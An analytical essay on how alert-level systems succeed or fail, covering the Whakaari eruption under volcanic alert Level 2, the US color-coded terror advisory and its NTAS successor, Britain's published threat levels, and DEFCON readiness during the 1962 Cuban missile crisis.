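Whakaari (White Island) is a volcano off New Zealand's North Island. Until 2019, companies took tourists there by boat and helicopter to walk on the crater floor. New Zealand has used volcanic alert levels since 1994, and the scale runs from 0 to 5, as Garlick explained for the monitoring service GeoNet. Levels 3 to 5 are for eruptions, so Level 2 is the highest a volcano can reach before it erupts.

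On November 18, 2019, GNS Science, the government's geological institute, raised the alert level for Whakaari to 2, which meant "moderate to heightened volcanic unrest". Its statement described the hazards on the island as greater than in the previous few weeks, according to 1News' *Volcanic activity ramps up on Whakaari/White Island, prompting 'hazard' warning* (2019). But RNZ's *Volcanic alert level rises on White Island* (2019) reported that day that a GNS volcanologist said tour groups could still visit.

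GNS kept the level at 2 in its December 3 bulletin, GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019). It described jets of mud and debris 20 to 30 meters high and warned that the volcano might be entering a period when eruptions were more likely than normal, and that eruptions at Level 2 could come with little or no warning. But operators would remember the statement that the activity did "not pose a direct hazard to visitors" while it stayed on the far side of the crater lake.

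Whakaari erupted at 2:11 p.m. on December 9, with 47 people on the island. Twenty-two of them died and the other 25 were injured, most of them seriously, according to RNZ's *Findings from first phase of Whakaari inquest 'valuable'* (2025).

*Automatic precursor recognition and real-time forecasting of sudden explosive volcanic eruptions* (Dempsey, Cronin and colleagues, 2020) reports that a panel of experts had put the chance of an eruption in the four weeks from December 2 at 8 to 14 percent. If visitors were on the island for a plausible three hours a day, the chance that an eruption in those weeks would catch some of them was between 1 and 2 percent. By the cost-loss rule, closing the island for four weeks was right if the lost business was worth less than 1 percent of the harm from such an eruption. That seems likely, since one eruption could catch 47 people, but an operator who knew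 only that the level was 2 could not have made this calculation.

WorkSafe New Zealand, the workplace safety regulator, charged 13 parties. Six pleaded guilty, a judge dismissed the charges against six others, and the last was found guilty on one count, according to Kinnard and Perry's *A trial of New Zealand tourism operators*. White Island Tours, which had brought 21 of the 22 victims to the island, pleaded guilty. In doing so, it acknowledged that its risk assessment had not adequately identified the danger of a large eruption without warning, according to Te Ao Māori News' *White Island Tours pleads guilty in Whakaari eruption case* (2023).

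In *WorkSafe v Whakaari Management Limited* (2023), the District Court of New Zealand found Whakaari Management, which leased the island and licensed the tours, guilty. The charge included a failure to review the hazards when the alert level changed. The company won its appeal in 2025, but the appeal judge, Simon Moore, said that the 47 people "should never have been there" and that their presence revealed "multiple systemic failures", according to The Nightly's *Whakaari*.

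An inquest was still hearing evidence in the fall of 2026. Tourism Ticker's *Inquest*, a running summary in the trade press, shows how differently people had understood the same alert level. Tim Barrow, a former director and chief pilot of Volcanic Air Safaris, said the company had relied too much on the alert levels when it decided to keep flying. White Island Tours had taken the December 3 bulletin as reassurance that its tours could continue. Three survivors had not understood the risks of going to the island. A court-appointed hazards expert said tourists should not go there, because steam-driven eruptions can come with little or no warning.

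If that expert is right, no trigger would have made the tours safe, and the alert level gave operators a reason to think there was a safe time to go. Under Winson and colleagues' scoring, Whakaari in 2019 would probably count as a success, since GNS raised the alert to Level 2, the highest step available, three weeks before the eruption. But Level 2 didn't require operators to change anything, and the tours continued.

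GNS later made its description of Level 2 much blunter. An update by Scott, in *Whakaari/White Island*, mentions "unpredictable and life-threatening steam driven eruptions".

### Would a fixed number have done better?

Dempsey and colleagues criticized New Zealand's system for being slow and inconsistent. After earlier steam-driven eruptions at Whakaari, scientists had raised the level from 1 to 2, from 1 to 3 and from 2 to 4, although the data were similar each time. Outside a crisis, experts also have other work, so a level can stay in place for a long time without review.

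Regulators of other dangers often set numerical risk limits in advance. According to Koessler and colleagues, in the British nuclear industry a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and a risk below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". A fixed limit makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing an inconvenient estimate, but it also gives the company a reason to produce low estimates.

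Dempsey and colleagues tried a fixed trigger at Whakaari by training a computer model on nine years of recordings from a single seismic station. The model consists of 100 decision trees, which are simple programs that sort data through a chain of yes-or-no questions. Every ten minutes, each tree predicts whether the volcano will erupt in the next 48 hours, and the model issues an alert if enough trees predict an eruption.

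With a cutoff of 80 trees, the model gave advance warning of five of the last seven eruptions, including 17 hours' warning in December 2019. Each time, the researchers had kept the data from around the eruption out of the training. The choice of cutoff had a large effect:

| Cutoff | Alerts in nine years | Share of time on alert | Chance of an eruption during an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 trees | 58 | 8.5% | 8.6% |
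| 93 of 100 trees | 26 | 2.5% | 15% |

Even when 80 trees out of 100 predicted an eruption, the chance of one was far below 80 percent, and more than nine alerts in ten were false. The higher cutoff avoided 32 alerts, or about 200 days on alert, but missed one more eruption. Dempsey and colleagues did not settle who should choose the cutoff. A tour company and its customers would probably choose differently because, as discussed earlier, the people who pay for false alarms are not always the people hurt by missed eruptions.

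These results are less impressive than they look, because the researchers already knew when the volcano had erupted. To show how misleading that can be, they built a second rule and deliberately tuned it to the same eruptions they used to test it. It used two hand-picked features of the tremor and issued only 12 alerts, half of which contained an eruption, but they expected it to do very badly in future. Nine years at Whakaari provided only five eruptive periods to learn from, and for rarer catastrophes there may be no examples at all.

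The model also missed the April 2016 eruption completely, because the signs before it were unlike those before the others. During the unrest of October 2013, it issued no alert before one eruption, even though the tremor was strong enough that a human would probably have worried. Dempsey and colleagues therefore wanted automatic forecasts to complement expert judgment rather than replace it. That seems right to me only if people have agreed beforehand what to do when the two disagree.

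### What rounding loses and gains

Whether experts or a computer choose the level, they have to round a continuous risk to one of a few steps. Suppose Level 2 covers risks from 1 to 10 percent. A farmer who should move the herd at 5 percent can't tell from the level whether to do so, but a neighbor who should act at 10 percent can, because the level changes there. The boundaries should therefore lie where many people's decisions change. Rounding also distorts changes in risk. A rise from 9 to 11 percent looks like a new emergency because it changes the level, even though a larger rise from 2 to 9 percent does not.

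The right boundaries between levels also depend on what the scale is for. *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, a study of New Zealand's levels, includes a diagram that divides the same range of volcanic activity in several ways. If the scale measures risk to people, a volcano on an empty island and one inside a city need different boundaries.

Alert levels give less detail than a percentage, but they let people plan in advance. A mayor and a school board can agree in a quiet year that schools will close at Level 3, so they don't have to argue about percentages during a crisis. Levels are also steadier than a number that changes every ten minutes. Dempsey and colleagues made their model's alerts steadier by ending an alert only after the forecast had stayed below the cutoff for 48 hours.

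Some people also defend rounding as more honest, because experts can rarely distinguish an 8 percent chance from a 9 percent one. Papale argues nearly the opposite in *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, saying that alert levels imply an ability to predict eruptions that scientists' knowledge of the volcano does not support. A level can hide how little scientists know. In 2026, officials kept Whakaari at Level 2 even as its activity declined, because they had no working monitoring equipment on the island, according to 1XX's *Gas Emissions Continue to Decline at Whakaari* (2026). That was a sensible precaution, but the number alone doesn't show whether the volcano is restless or the scientists lack data.

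An agency can publish a probability next to the alert level, as GNS Science did three days after the 2019 Whakaari eruption. It lowered the volcano to Level 2 because it was no longer erupting, but in *Risk of Whakaari/White Island eruption remains high* (2019) it put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50 to 60 percent. Whakaari was also at Level 2 before the eruption, when the experts' estimate works out at less than 1 percent a day.

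## Why the US color-coded terror advisory lost belief

Officials who warn of terrorism usually can't publish their evidence, because it may show the attackers what the government knows. The public has to take the alert level on trust, whereas a volcano observatory can publish its readings for anyone who wants to check the level. Americans at first trusted the Homeland Security Advisory System, the color-coded scheme that ran from March 2002 to April 2011. But by late 2004, according to Shapiro and Cohen, even the police almost completely ignored it.

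### Five colors without criteria

In the month after the September 11 attacks, the US government warned several times that more attacks might come, and people complained that the warnings were too general to be useful. Tom Ridge, who then ran the White House Office of Homeland Security, promised in December 2001 to standardize them. On March 12, 2002, he announced five levels: green for low risk, blue for guarded, yellow for elevated, orange for high and red for severe.

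President Bush's directive listed general measures for each color, according to a Congressional Research Service summary. At yellow, federal agencies would watch critical locations more closely. At orange, they would let only essential staff into their buildings and consider canceling public events. Red could mean closing public and government facilities.

Nobody had written down how much evidence each color required. Officials had to weigh whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and imminent, and how grave the consequences could be, but they had no rule for what combination made a risk "high". Shapiro and Cohen point out that an earlier federal plan, from January 2001, had described in detail the intelligence needed for each of its alert levels. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the colors worked in practice. Its early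 findings, presented in *Homeland Security* (Yim, 2004), were that officials at the new Department of Homeland Security (DHS) had no explicit criteria for raising or lowering the level, and that they said the decision involved some subjectivity.

The planned response to each alert level was also unfinished. An official told Shapiro and Cohen that the designers wanted agencies and local officials to write it themselves. The White House would supply the five levels, and they would have 12 months to say what they would do at each one. The president and the senior security officials on the Homeland Security Council could then choose a level, perhaps for a single region, knowing which actions would follow. The designers expected agencies and local officials to comply because they would be following their own plans. But they had more pressing work and never produced the protocols. Shapiro and Cohen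 presume that each expected somebody else to do it.

As a result, local police chiefs couldn't tell from an orange alert what the government had learned or what they should do about it. Some heard about alerts from the news before the government notified them. The chief in Portland, Maine, told a Senate committee in 2003 that the news came from CNN and official notice arrived eight hours later.

Within weeks of the launch, the American Psychological Association pointed out that people understand words like "high" and "severe" differently. It also objected to using one color for both the probability and the seriousness of an attack, and suggested that a level might instead stand for something like a low probability of a very serious attack.

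### The record

By mid-2007 the level had never gone below yellow, so two of the five colors had gone unused. The Congressional Research Service listed every increase up to January 2008:

| Raised | Level and scope | Days | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Orange, nationwide | 13 | Debriefing of a senior al-Qaeda operative |
| February 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 20 | Reports suggesting attacks on apartment buildings and hotels |
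| March 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 25 | Expected al-Qaeda attacks in response to the Iraq war |
| May 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 10 | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| December 2003 | Orange, nationwide | 19 | More communication among terrorists |
| August 2004 | Orange, financial firms in three areas | 98 | Al-Qaeda plans against financial institutions |
| July 2005 | Orange, mass transit | 36 | Bombings in London |
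| August 2006 | Red, then orange, for flights | 3 at red | Plot to bomb flights from Britain |

Shapiro and Cohen count eight moves to orange, while the Congressional Research Service counts seven to orange and one to red. Shapiro and Cohen probably also count the orange level for international flights that followed the red one in August 2006.

None of the orange alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Officials publicly linked only the August 2004 alert to later arrests, which took place in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them. The alerts may have deterred attacks without anyone finding out, but DHS had no results to show people who asked what the precautions had been for.

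DHS also changed the level for reasons that had little to do with the threat. In late February 2003 the administration lowered it from orange to yellow to leave room to raise it again when the Iraq war began. An unnamed official explained that the alternative was red, which would shut public facilities and might cause panic. The level was back at orange less than three weeks later. Avoiding a needless red alert made some sense, but anyone who read the explanation learned that yellow did not necessarily mean the danger had fallen.

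In September 2003, after criticism from the Congressional Research Service, DHS adopted a stricter internal rule to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. Less than two years later, after the London bombings, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for mass transit while saying that there was "no specific, credible information" of an imminent attack at home. He lowered it a month later because there were no specific threats, though he had reported none when he raised it either.

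Chertoff's decision was defensible. Bombers had just struck trains in an allied capital, and a few weeks of extra patrols might have been worthwhile even if the chance of a copycat attack was small. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap precaution needs little evidence, but DHS had announced a different rule.

### The suspicion of politics

On August 1, 2004, three months before a presidential election, Ridge raised the level for financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington. This was the most specific alert so far, although it was based on al-Qaeda planning that had begun before September 11, 2001. The same day Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic nomination, told CNN that Bush played terrorism as a "trump card" whenever the news was bad. Dean added that no one could know how much of the alert was real and how much was politics.

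In a survey that month, 38 percent of likely voters believed that the alerts might be used for political reasons, though not necessarily that they had been. This suspicion mattered because the scheme depended on voluntary cooperation. The Democratic candidate, John Kerry, promised to abolish the system.

The alert ended on November 10, eight days after the election. We can't tell anyone's motives from the date. Critics could also have called it political if Ridge had lowered the level in October.

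The president did have something to gain from terrorism warnings. Shapiro and Cohen cite a 2004 study by the sociologist Robb Willer, who compared the warnings with Bush's weekly Gallup approval ratings. Approval rose by an average of 3 points after increases in the color level. For major warnings of all kinds, the gain was 2.75 points after Willer controlled for the economy and other events that usually affect approval. Approval of Bush's handling of the economy also rose.

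Willer's result suggests that officials could be tempted to issue warnings for political gain, but it doesn't show that any did. People often rally behind a leader when they feel threatened, so an honest warning could raise approval too. But when the evidence for an alert is secret, an honest official can't easily prove that political gain played no part in the decision to issue it.

Ridge gave some support to the suspicion after leaving office. In May 2005 *USA Today* quoted him as saying that some people had at times been "really aggressive about raising it, and we said, 'For that?'" Shapiro and Cohen took this as tacit confirmation that political pressure had influenced decisions. The only kinder explanation they saw was that Ridge, as secretary of homeland security, had lacked access to the intelligence that alarmed the others. But his words also suggest that DHS sometimes resisted raising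 the alert level. They describe a dispute over whether the evidence was good enough, which officials could have had for reasons unrelated to elections.

### Vague warnings and local bills

Most of the local officials who complained about the alerts had more practical objections. Yim told Congress that DHS had typically given agencies, firms and the public only general reasons for a change, without a place or a time. DHS was more specific in December 2003, when it named aviation and certain areas as at particular risk. Federal agencies wanted to know which region, industry, site or event was in danger. One state official said this would let the state concentrate its protection instead of spreading it everywhere. A local official wanted the details to go to police across the country, even in places not under threat, so they could work out whether an attack elsewhere would affect them.

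Cities paid for much of the response. A United States Conference of Mayors survey of 145 cities found that a heightened alert cost an additional $70 million a week, according to the Congressional Research Service. At that rate, the 19-day alert of December 2003 would have cost about $190 million. The federal government refunded part of this spending, but only to places that held certain security grants. The alerts also had indirect costs, such as canceled school trips to the capital.

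Local officials gradually did less in response to the alerts. For the first orange alert, police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on 12-hour shifts, but did nothing as drastic for later ones. Utah raised its level for the first alert, then stayed at yellow because the federal warnings were not specific enough. When Ridge advised closing a street beside Independence Hall in Philadelphia, the mayor kept it open to protect traffic and tourism. In 2003 polling, only 9 percent of people said they had changed their routines in response to the alerts.

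### Shapiro and Cohen's explanation

Shapiro and Cohen argue that Washington had to persuade states and firms to protect themselves, either by sharing its evidence or by earning their trust. Their formula shows how much convincing this takes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant manager believes an orange alert means a 10 percent chance of an attack somewhere in the country, and that there are 5,000 equally likely targets. The manager's plant then has a 1 in 50,000 chance of being attacked, so extra guards costing $20,000 are worthwhile only if they would prevent at least $1 billion in losses from an attack there. If the alert covers just 50 plants, the chance rises to 1 in 500 and the guards need to prevent only $10 million in losses. If the manager distrusts that narrower alert and puts the chance of any attack at 2 percent, they need to prevent $50 million.

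A nationwide alert therefore gave people little reason to spend money, even if they believed it. A narrow alert could give people reason to act despite some distrust, but DHS issued only national alerts for most of the scheme's first two years.

The need to deter attacks made the problem harder, because attackers can change targets. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the US embassy in Jakarta but found it too well protected. To discourage an attack altogether, an alert has to persuade a large share of possible targets to protect themselves. Shapiro and Cohen expected a tipping point, after which the few unprotected sites would become so attractive to attackers that their owners would have to pay for protection too. The color alerts did not persuade enough people to get near that point.

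The government shared little of the evidence behind its alerts, so it needed the public to trust it. It had a good deal of that trust in 2002, but the system's designers assumed it would last and included no way to repair it. Each alert without a visible result made the next one less believable. Journalists then took the alerts less seriously, which reduced their credibility further.

Even people who believed an alert might not respond as federal officials expected. In large national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants were unsure what agencies should do during a red alert. One state decided to guard its bankruptcy courts, reasoning that a red alert would hurt the economy, cause foreclosures and enrage farmers. Another wanted to protect a remote rail junction because 90 percent of its cattle passed through it. A major city planned to evacuate its residents into a neighboring state after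 a radiological attack but had not told that state, whose own plan for a red alert included closing the highways.

Shapiro and Cohen explain convincingly why the scheme gave people so little reason to act, but they are less able to say which of its faults did the most damage. Local officials cut back because the alerts were vague, expensive and increasingly hard to believe, all at the same time, and there was no version of the scheme with only one of these faults to compare it with. Much of the evidence comes from interviews and individual cases, but nobody they spoke to thought the system had been effective.

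### Agreeing on the measures in advance

They proposed negotiating the response before the next alert. A color alone would trigger cheap steps that make sense in any emergency, such as updating the phone numbers of colleagues in other agencies. Federal, state and local officials and private firms would also agree on a list of extra measures, such as escorts for certain hazardous shipments or twice as many guards at particular plants. The Homeland Security Council could then announce a color plus measures A, B and C for a named region.

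For each set of measures, the parties would also agree on what kind of intelligence could trigger it, and more disruptive measures would require stronger evidence. If the government later asked a chemical company for an expensive measure, the company would know roughly how serious the intelligence was without seeing it, so the sources would stay secret.

The idea rests on research into procedural fairness. When people can't tell whether an authority deserves their trust, they are more willing to cooperate if they think it decided by a fair process. Nobody had tested this on terrorism alerts, and a company that helped write the rules might still refuse to pay when the time came. But the negotiations would have practical uses even if they created no trust. For example, the city and its neighbor would have discovered that one planned to send evacuees down highways the other planned to close.

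The main objection to Shapiro and Cohen's proposal is that the White House had already tried something similar. The original design depended on protocols from agencies and local governments, which had to do the work and got nothing in return. Shapiro and Cohen therefore wanted to make participation a condition of federal security grants and to begin with the 46 most threatened urban areas. They admitted that the negotiations would be costly and might reveal what kinds of intelligence trigger an alert. They also expected the colors' poor reputation to make it hard to win political support for more spending on them.

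### The case for the colors

Shapiro and Cohen concede some points to the system's defenders. They found that its designers had studied military and diplomatic warning systems, including DEFCON, and had tried to use terms that many different users would understand, though many people assumed they had thrown the system together in a panic. The colors also gave states a common vocabulary as they revised their emergency plans.

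In 2009 a task force reviewed the system for the secretary of homeland security, and Security Debrief published the conclusions. The task force thought the system had worked reasonably well for institutions such as police forces and companies, particularly once the alerts became narrower. Thousands of organizations had written detailed plans around the levels, which the task force called a major contribution to the country's readiness. But it thought the system communicated poorly with the public, whose attitude was at best indifferent.

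Half of the members wanted to keep the colors because they were easy to understand, while the other half thought the colors had lost too much credibility to be worth saving. All of them wanted narrower alerts, more detail about each threat, advice that people could act on, and an explanation from DHS afterward of what had happened to the threat. Their agreement on these reforms suggests that the colors themselves were not the main problem.

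The task force judged the system's origins more harshly than Shapiro and Cohen did. It said officials had built the system quickly in a crisis, relied on improvised procedures and never had a dedicated staff. Both accounts may be right, since officials could have thought carefully about the five levels without putting anyone in charge of using them. The task force's praise for the planning is hard to reconcile with the confusion in the national exercises, although four more years of work may have helped.

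### Why levels rise more easily than they fall

The task force singled out one fault, that the level went up more easily than it came down. It said "the escalators need to run both ways."

If a secretary of homeland security lowers the alert level and an attack follows, everyone will know who made the decision. Leaving the level alone is much safer for the secretary, because the warning will be in place if there is an attack, and few people will ask why the alert is still in force if nothing happens. The overtime bills also go to the cities while the alert continues.

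The cost-loss rule shows the size of the distortion. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an alert costs the country $70 million a week and would prevent $7 billion of harm if an attack came. The country should end the alert once the weekly chance of an attack falls below 1 percent. But the secretary doesn't pay the $70 million. If blame for an attack would be 1,000 times worse for the secretary than a week of complaints from mayors, the secretary will keep the alert in place until the chance falls below 0.1 percent. When the chance is between 0.1 and 1 percent, the alert continues even though the country would be better off without it.

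The record fits this account fairly well. The five nationwide orange alerts, which were expensive for cities, lasted between 10 and 25 days. The two that covered a single industry lasted 36 and 98 days. International flights were still at orange in January 2008, more than 17 months after the plot that prompted the alert. Yellow required so little that hardly anyone had a reason to demand its removal, and the level never fell below it. There may be other explanations. For example, the narrow alerts may have rested on better intelligence, and the danger to aircraft may have lasted longer.

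To get the alert level down, the task force proposed cutting the five levels to three and renaming the normal state "guarded", since the country would always be on guard to some extent. Any higher level would drop back to guarded within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it. Of the seven orange alerts that had ended by 2008, five had lasted more than 15 days.

When an alert expires by default, officials must justify extending it, but they can cite the rule if they let it lapse. This works only if renewal requires real evidence. Otherwise, officials can simply renew the alert every two weeks.

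### Alerts with expiry dates

In April 2011, DHS replaced the colors with the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS). Under NTAS, DHS would issue alerts about particular threats, each with a description of the danger and an end date, instead of keeping the whole country at a permanent level. The two kinds of alert, "elevated" and "imminent", both required credible and specific information.

DHS then issued no public alerts for more than three years, even around the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. *Silent Warning* (Brush, 2014), a master's thesis, observed that the public might lack confidence in NTAS because it had no track record to judge it by, whereas the colors had been overexposed. Brush still judged NTAS effective, partly because it also supported decisions inside the government. That verdict deserves some caution because Brush was the official who coordinated the system.

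The standard may have been too high for public use. Officials rarely have credible, specific intelligence about a plot, and when they do, they may prefer to arrest the plotters without warning them. In December 2015 DHS added a third type of advisory, the bulletin, for threats that did not justify an alert. DHS said a bulletin would summarize an issue and outline what the government was doing and how the public could help. Jeh Johnson, then the secretary, issued the first one on December 16, as Security Magazine's *Homeland Security to Begin Issuing New Threat Advisories* (2015) reported. The second followed the 2016 attack on the Pulse nightclub in Orlando, according to HSToday's *DHS Issues New Terror Alert ‘Bulletin’ After Orlando Attack*.

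Bulletins had expiry dates, but DHS could renew them. Security Sales & Integration's *DHS Reissues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* describes how Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen extended one in May 2018 that warned of homegrown terrorists and violent extremists from abroad. The bulletin of June 2022 was the sixth since January 2021 and was due to run until the end of November, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022). It referred to a "continued heightened threat environment". Another, issued in May 2023, was valid for about six months. There may have been gaps between them, but for much of this period the bulletins must have looked rather like the old permanent yellow, because a threat level that stays "heightened" for two years becomes the usual one.

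DHS seems to have recognized this. In its *Homeland Threat Assessment 2024* (2023), it moved the general description of the threat into an annual report and reserved bulletins for a specific or imminent danger or a change in the threat level. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025), the last old-style bulletin expired in November 2023, and the next one came nineteen months later. DHS issued it on June 22, 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran. This *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) was much closer to the original idea. It named a cause, the conflict with Iran, and a likely consequence, low-level cyberattacks by pro-Iranian hackers, and it expired after three months.

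When a larger war with Iran began on February 28, 2026, no such warning followed. The Independent's *DHS hasn’t published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reported on March 17 that DHS had not updated NTAS since the previous June, despite several violent attacks in the United States, including one on a synagogue in Michigan. Tom Warrick, a former counterterrorism official at DHS, called the silence "baffling". A lapse in federal funding may be part of the explanation. A notice on the NTAS website said that nobody was actively managing the site during the lapse, according to HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article that argued this was no excuse.

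Jao, Hesson and Bose (2026) reported in *White House halts security bulletin warning of Iran-related threats* that the White House also held back a separate warning meant for state and local police. In the fuller version of their story in Dawn, an administration official told them that the draft needed an accuracy check, offered too little insight and was badly written. That may well be true, since vague and badly explained warnings had greatly harmed the color system. But outsiders could not read the draft, so they were no better able to judge the decision than voters were in August 2004, when people complained that the government was warning too much.

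Federal agencies were still writing warnings later in the year. ABC30 Fresno's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary warns foreign terrorist groups continue* (2026) describes a September bulletin that ABC News reviewed.

Expiry dates solved part of the stand-down problem, because old warnings no longer stayed in force through neglect. But they also created periods with no alert, which are hard to interpret. The color system always showed a level, even if it was usually yellow, whereas the absence of an NTAS alert can mean that the danger is low, that officials have chosen to keep quiet, or that nobody is maintaining the website.

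### Britain's published levels

Britain kept a permanent scale and tried to take politics out of it. In August 2006 it began publishing its threat levels, which it had long kept from the public. Analysts at the Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre set the levels together with MI5, the domestic security service. The British government's page *Terrorism and national emergencies* lists five levels. "Low" means that an attack is highly unlikely, "moderate" that it is possible but not likely, "substantial" that it is likely, "severe" that it is highly likely, and "critical" that it is highly likely in the near future.

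These definitions avoid one fault of the American colors because they describe only how likely an attack is, not how serious it would be. The government keeps separate response levels for its own buildings and staff. Australia's scale at the time of the American colors also covered only probability. Officials there left the level unchanged after the 2005 London bombings, but critics still complained that the scale was too general.

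But only the "critical" level mentions a time. An attack may be unlikely this week and very likely within ten years, so "an attack is likely" means little without a time frame. The missing time frame also makes the level hard to prove wrong. If no attack comes for a year, the analysts can still say one was likely.

British levels have no expiry date and can stay in place for years. The national level had been substantial, meaning that an attack was likely, for over four years before the analysts raised it to severe on April 30, 2026, according to CIR Magazine's *Terrorism threat level raised for first time in four years*. The day before, a stabbing in Golders Green, in north London, had seriously injured two members of the Jewish community. The level was still severe on September 22, as shown in Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

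The security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that the analysts had made their assessment independently, and he called it an agreed view based on all relevant intelligence (*UK National Threat Level*, 2026). The government added in *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) that the stabbing was not the only reason for the change, because the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups had been rising for some time. Jarvis's department also told Parliament that investigators were handling record numbers of cases (*Security Minister statement on national security and threat level*).

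But if the threat had been rising for some time, why did the level rise only after an attack? The stabbing may have been the last piece of evidence the analysts needed. It may also have made it easier for them to do what they could have done earlier, since nobody would criticize them for raising the level that day.

In Britain, independent analysts set the threat level. They have no election to win, which addresses the suspicion of electoral motives that most hurt the American color-coded system in 2004. But an analyst who recommends returning the level to "substantial" may still fear blame if an attack follows the next week, and because the level has no expiry date, no rule forces analysts to review it.

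## What a level obliges people to do: DEFCON and Covid-19 tiers

When the US military raises its DEFCON level, thousands of people have to carry out specific tasks, some within minutes. Most people in Britain, by contrast, don't have to do anything when analysts raise the national threat level to "severe". The Covid-19 tiers that several governments wrote into law in 2020 also worked as orders, since a change of tier could close every restaurant in a region. Officials who set levels like these don't have to persuade anyone to act, but they are responsible for everything the order causes.

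### A readiness scale that people mistake for a warning

DEFCON describes how ready American forces are to fight, though many people think of it as a gauge of danger. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025), for example, calls it a "ranking of perceived nuclear threat level". Commanders usually raise the alert level because they are worried, but they have also raised it to impress an adversary, and once mainly to secure the gates of their bases. Smithsonian magazine's *Go To DEFCON 3* says screenwriters often forget that lower numbers are more serious.

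The scale was a solution to an internal problem. Until 1959 each command had its own readiness conditions, and a declassified history from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defense command, records the fear that this could cause "great confusion and misinterpretation in an emergency". A joint exercise called Top Hand had already produced such mix-ups. The Joint Chiefs of Staff approved a uniform system on August 25, 1959, and it took effect on November 1. NORAD matched the new levels to its own:

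| Level | Exercise code name | NORAD's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| DEFCON 5 | Fade Out | Normal readiness |
| DEFCON 4 | Double Take | Normal readiness, with a closer intelligence watch |
| DEFCON 3 | Round House | Increased readiness, lower two steps |
| DEFCON 2 | Fast Pace | Increased readiness, upper two steps |
| DEFCON 1 | Cocked Pistol | Maximum readiness |

When the level changes, commanders must carry out a plan they already have. Some of these plans are now public. The National Security Archive (2019), a research institute in Washington, posted "Emergency War Orders" from 1964 that detail the role of the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the American nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

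A level can also allow people to do things they normally may not. Under a 1959 agreement with Canada, American interceptors could carry nuclear air-to-air weapons into Canadian airspace once NORAD's commander had declared "Air Defense Readiness", the equivalent of DEFCON 1.

The public has no part in this. Another 1959 agreement let the American and Canadian governments decide whether to announce the change when they consulted about raising NORAD's readiness. Even military personnel don't always know the scale well. In January 1991, the captain of the battleship USS *Wisconsin* told the crew that the ship was at DEFCON 2, and one officer looked the term up in a spy novel.

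Since 1959, commanders have raised the level for a single region or unit at least a dozen times. Smithsonian magazine counts only four worldwide increases. The first was in May 1960, after Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev walked out of a summit in Paris over an American spy plane. The others came in 1962, 1973 and 2001, and none went beyond DEFCON 3 for all forces.

### SAC at DEFCON 2, October 1962

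On October 22, 1962, President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba and that the US Navy would blockade the island. American forces went to DEFCON 3. Two days later the Strategic Air Command went to DEFCON 2, one step below readiness for general war. According to Burr and Kimball, neither superpower ever put its nuclear forces on such high alert again.

The level set off a huge amount of work, and *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Norris, 2012) reconstructs much of it. SAC spread its B-47 bombers over more airfields and raised the number of long-range missiles ready to launch from 132 to a peak of 182. The number changed daily, and even hourly, with maintenance and the supply of liquid oxygen. Nine of the missiles were at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California, where crews fitted them with nuclear warheads at sites built for testing and training. On November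 4, SAC had 2,962 nuclear weapons ready.

SAC reached that peak a week after Khrushchev agreed on October 28 to remove his missiles, when most of the world thought the crisis was over. The Americans weren't yet sure he would remove them, and Soviet bombers were still in Cuba, so SAC stayed at DEFCON 2 until November 21. It returned to DEFCON 4, its normal level, on November 27.

The political scientist Scott Sagan searched military archives for what had gone wrong during the alert and published the results in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). *The Missiles of 1962* (Katzenstein 2025) retells several of the cases. On the night of October 25, a sentry at a base near Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, fired at it and sounded the sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, the wrong bell rang, signaling that war had begun. Pilots ran to their planes and headed down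 the runway, and an officer had to drive out in front of them to stop them taking off.

Vandenberg had scheduled a missile test before the crisis began. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of how the base launched the missile over the Pacific at 4 a.m. on October 26, while crews at neighboring launch sites were loading nuclear warheads. Senior officials in Washington were closely watching the Soviet missiles in Cuba but didn't know about the test. It went ahead because nothing in the alert plans required the base to cancel a routine test.

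Two days later, radar operators in Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit near Tampa, Florida. NORAD waited, and nothing exploded. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* explains that the operators had been running a test tape of a simulated attack from Cuba when a real satellite came over the horizon. The facility that normally warned them about satellites hadn't done so because it was busy with other work during the crisis, and overlapping radars that could have checked the report weren't working.

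Sagan used these cases to compare two theories. According to the first, organizations can make dangerous technology very safe through training, discipline and backup systems. According to the second, any system whose parts are complicated and tightly linked will occasionally have serious accidents, however careful people are. Sagan found evidence for both but preferred the second, because military organizations had resisted learning from their mistakes.

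An alert can raise the risk of an accidental launch, even though no weapon went off in these incidents. It tests the safeguards more often, because there are more armed planes on runways and more nervous sentries. It can also weaken them, as it did when the satellite-tracking facility took on other duties. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns to take missiles off high alert, concedes that in most past incidents only one or two things went wrong and other safeguards remained. Still, twenty-two years without an accidental launch at DEFCON 4 would be fairly weak evidence about the risk during a month at DEFCON 2.

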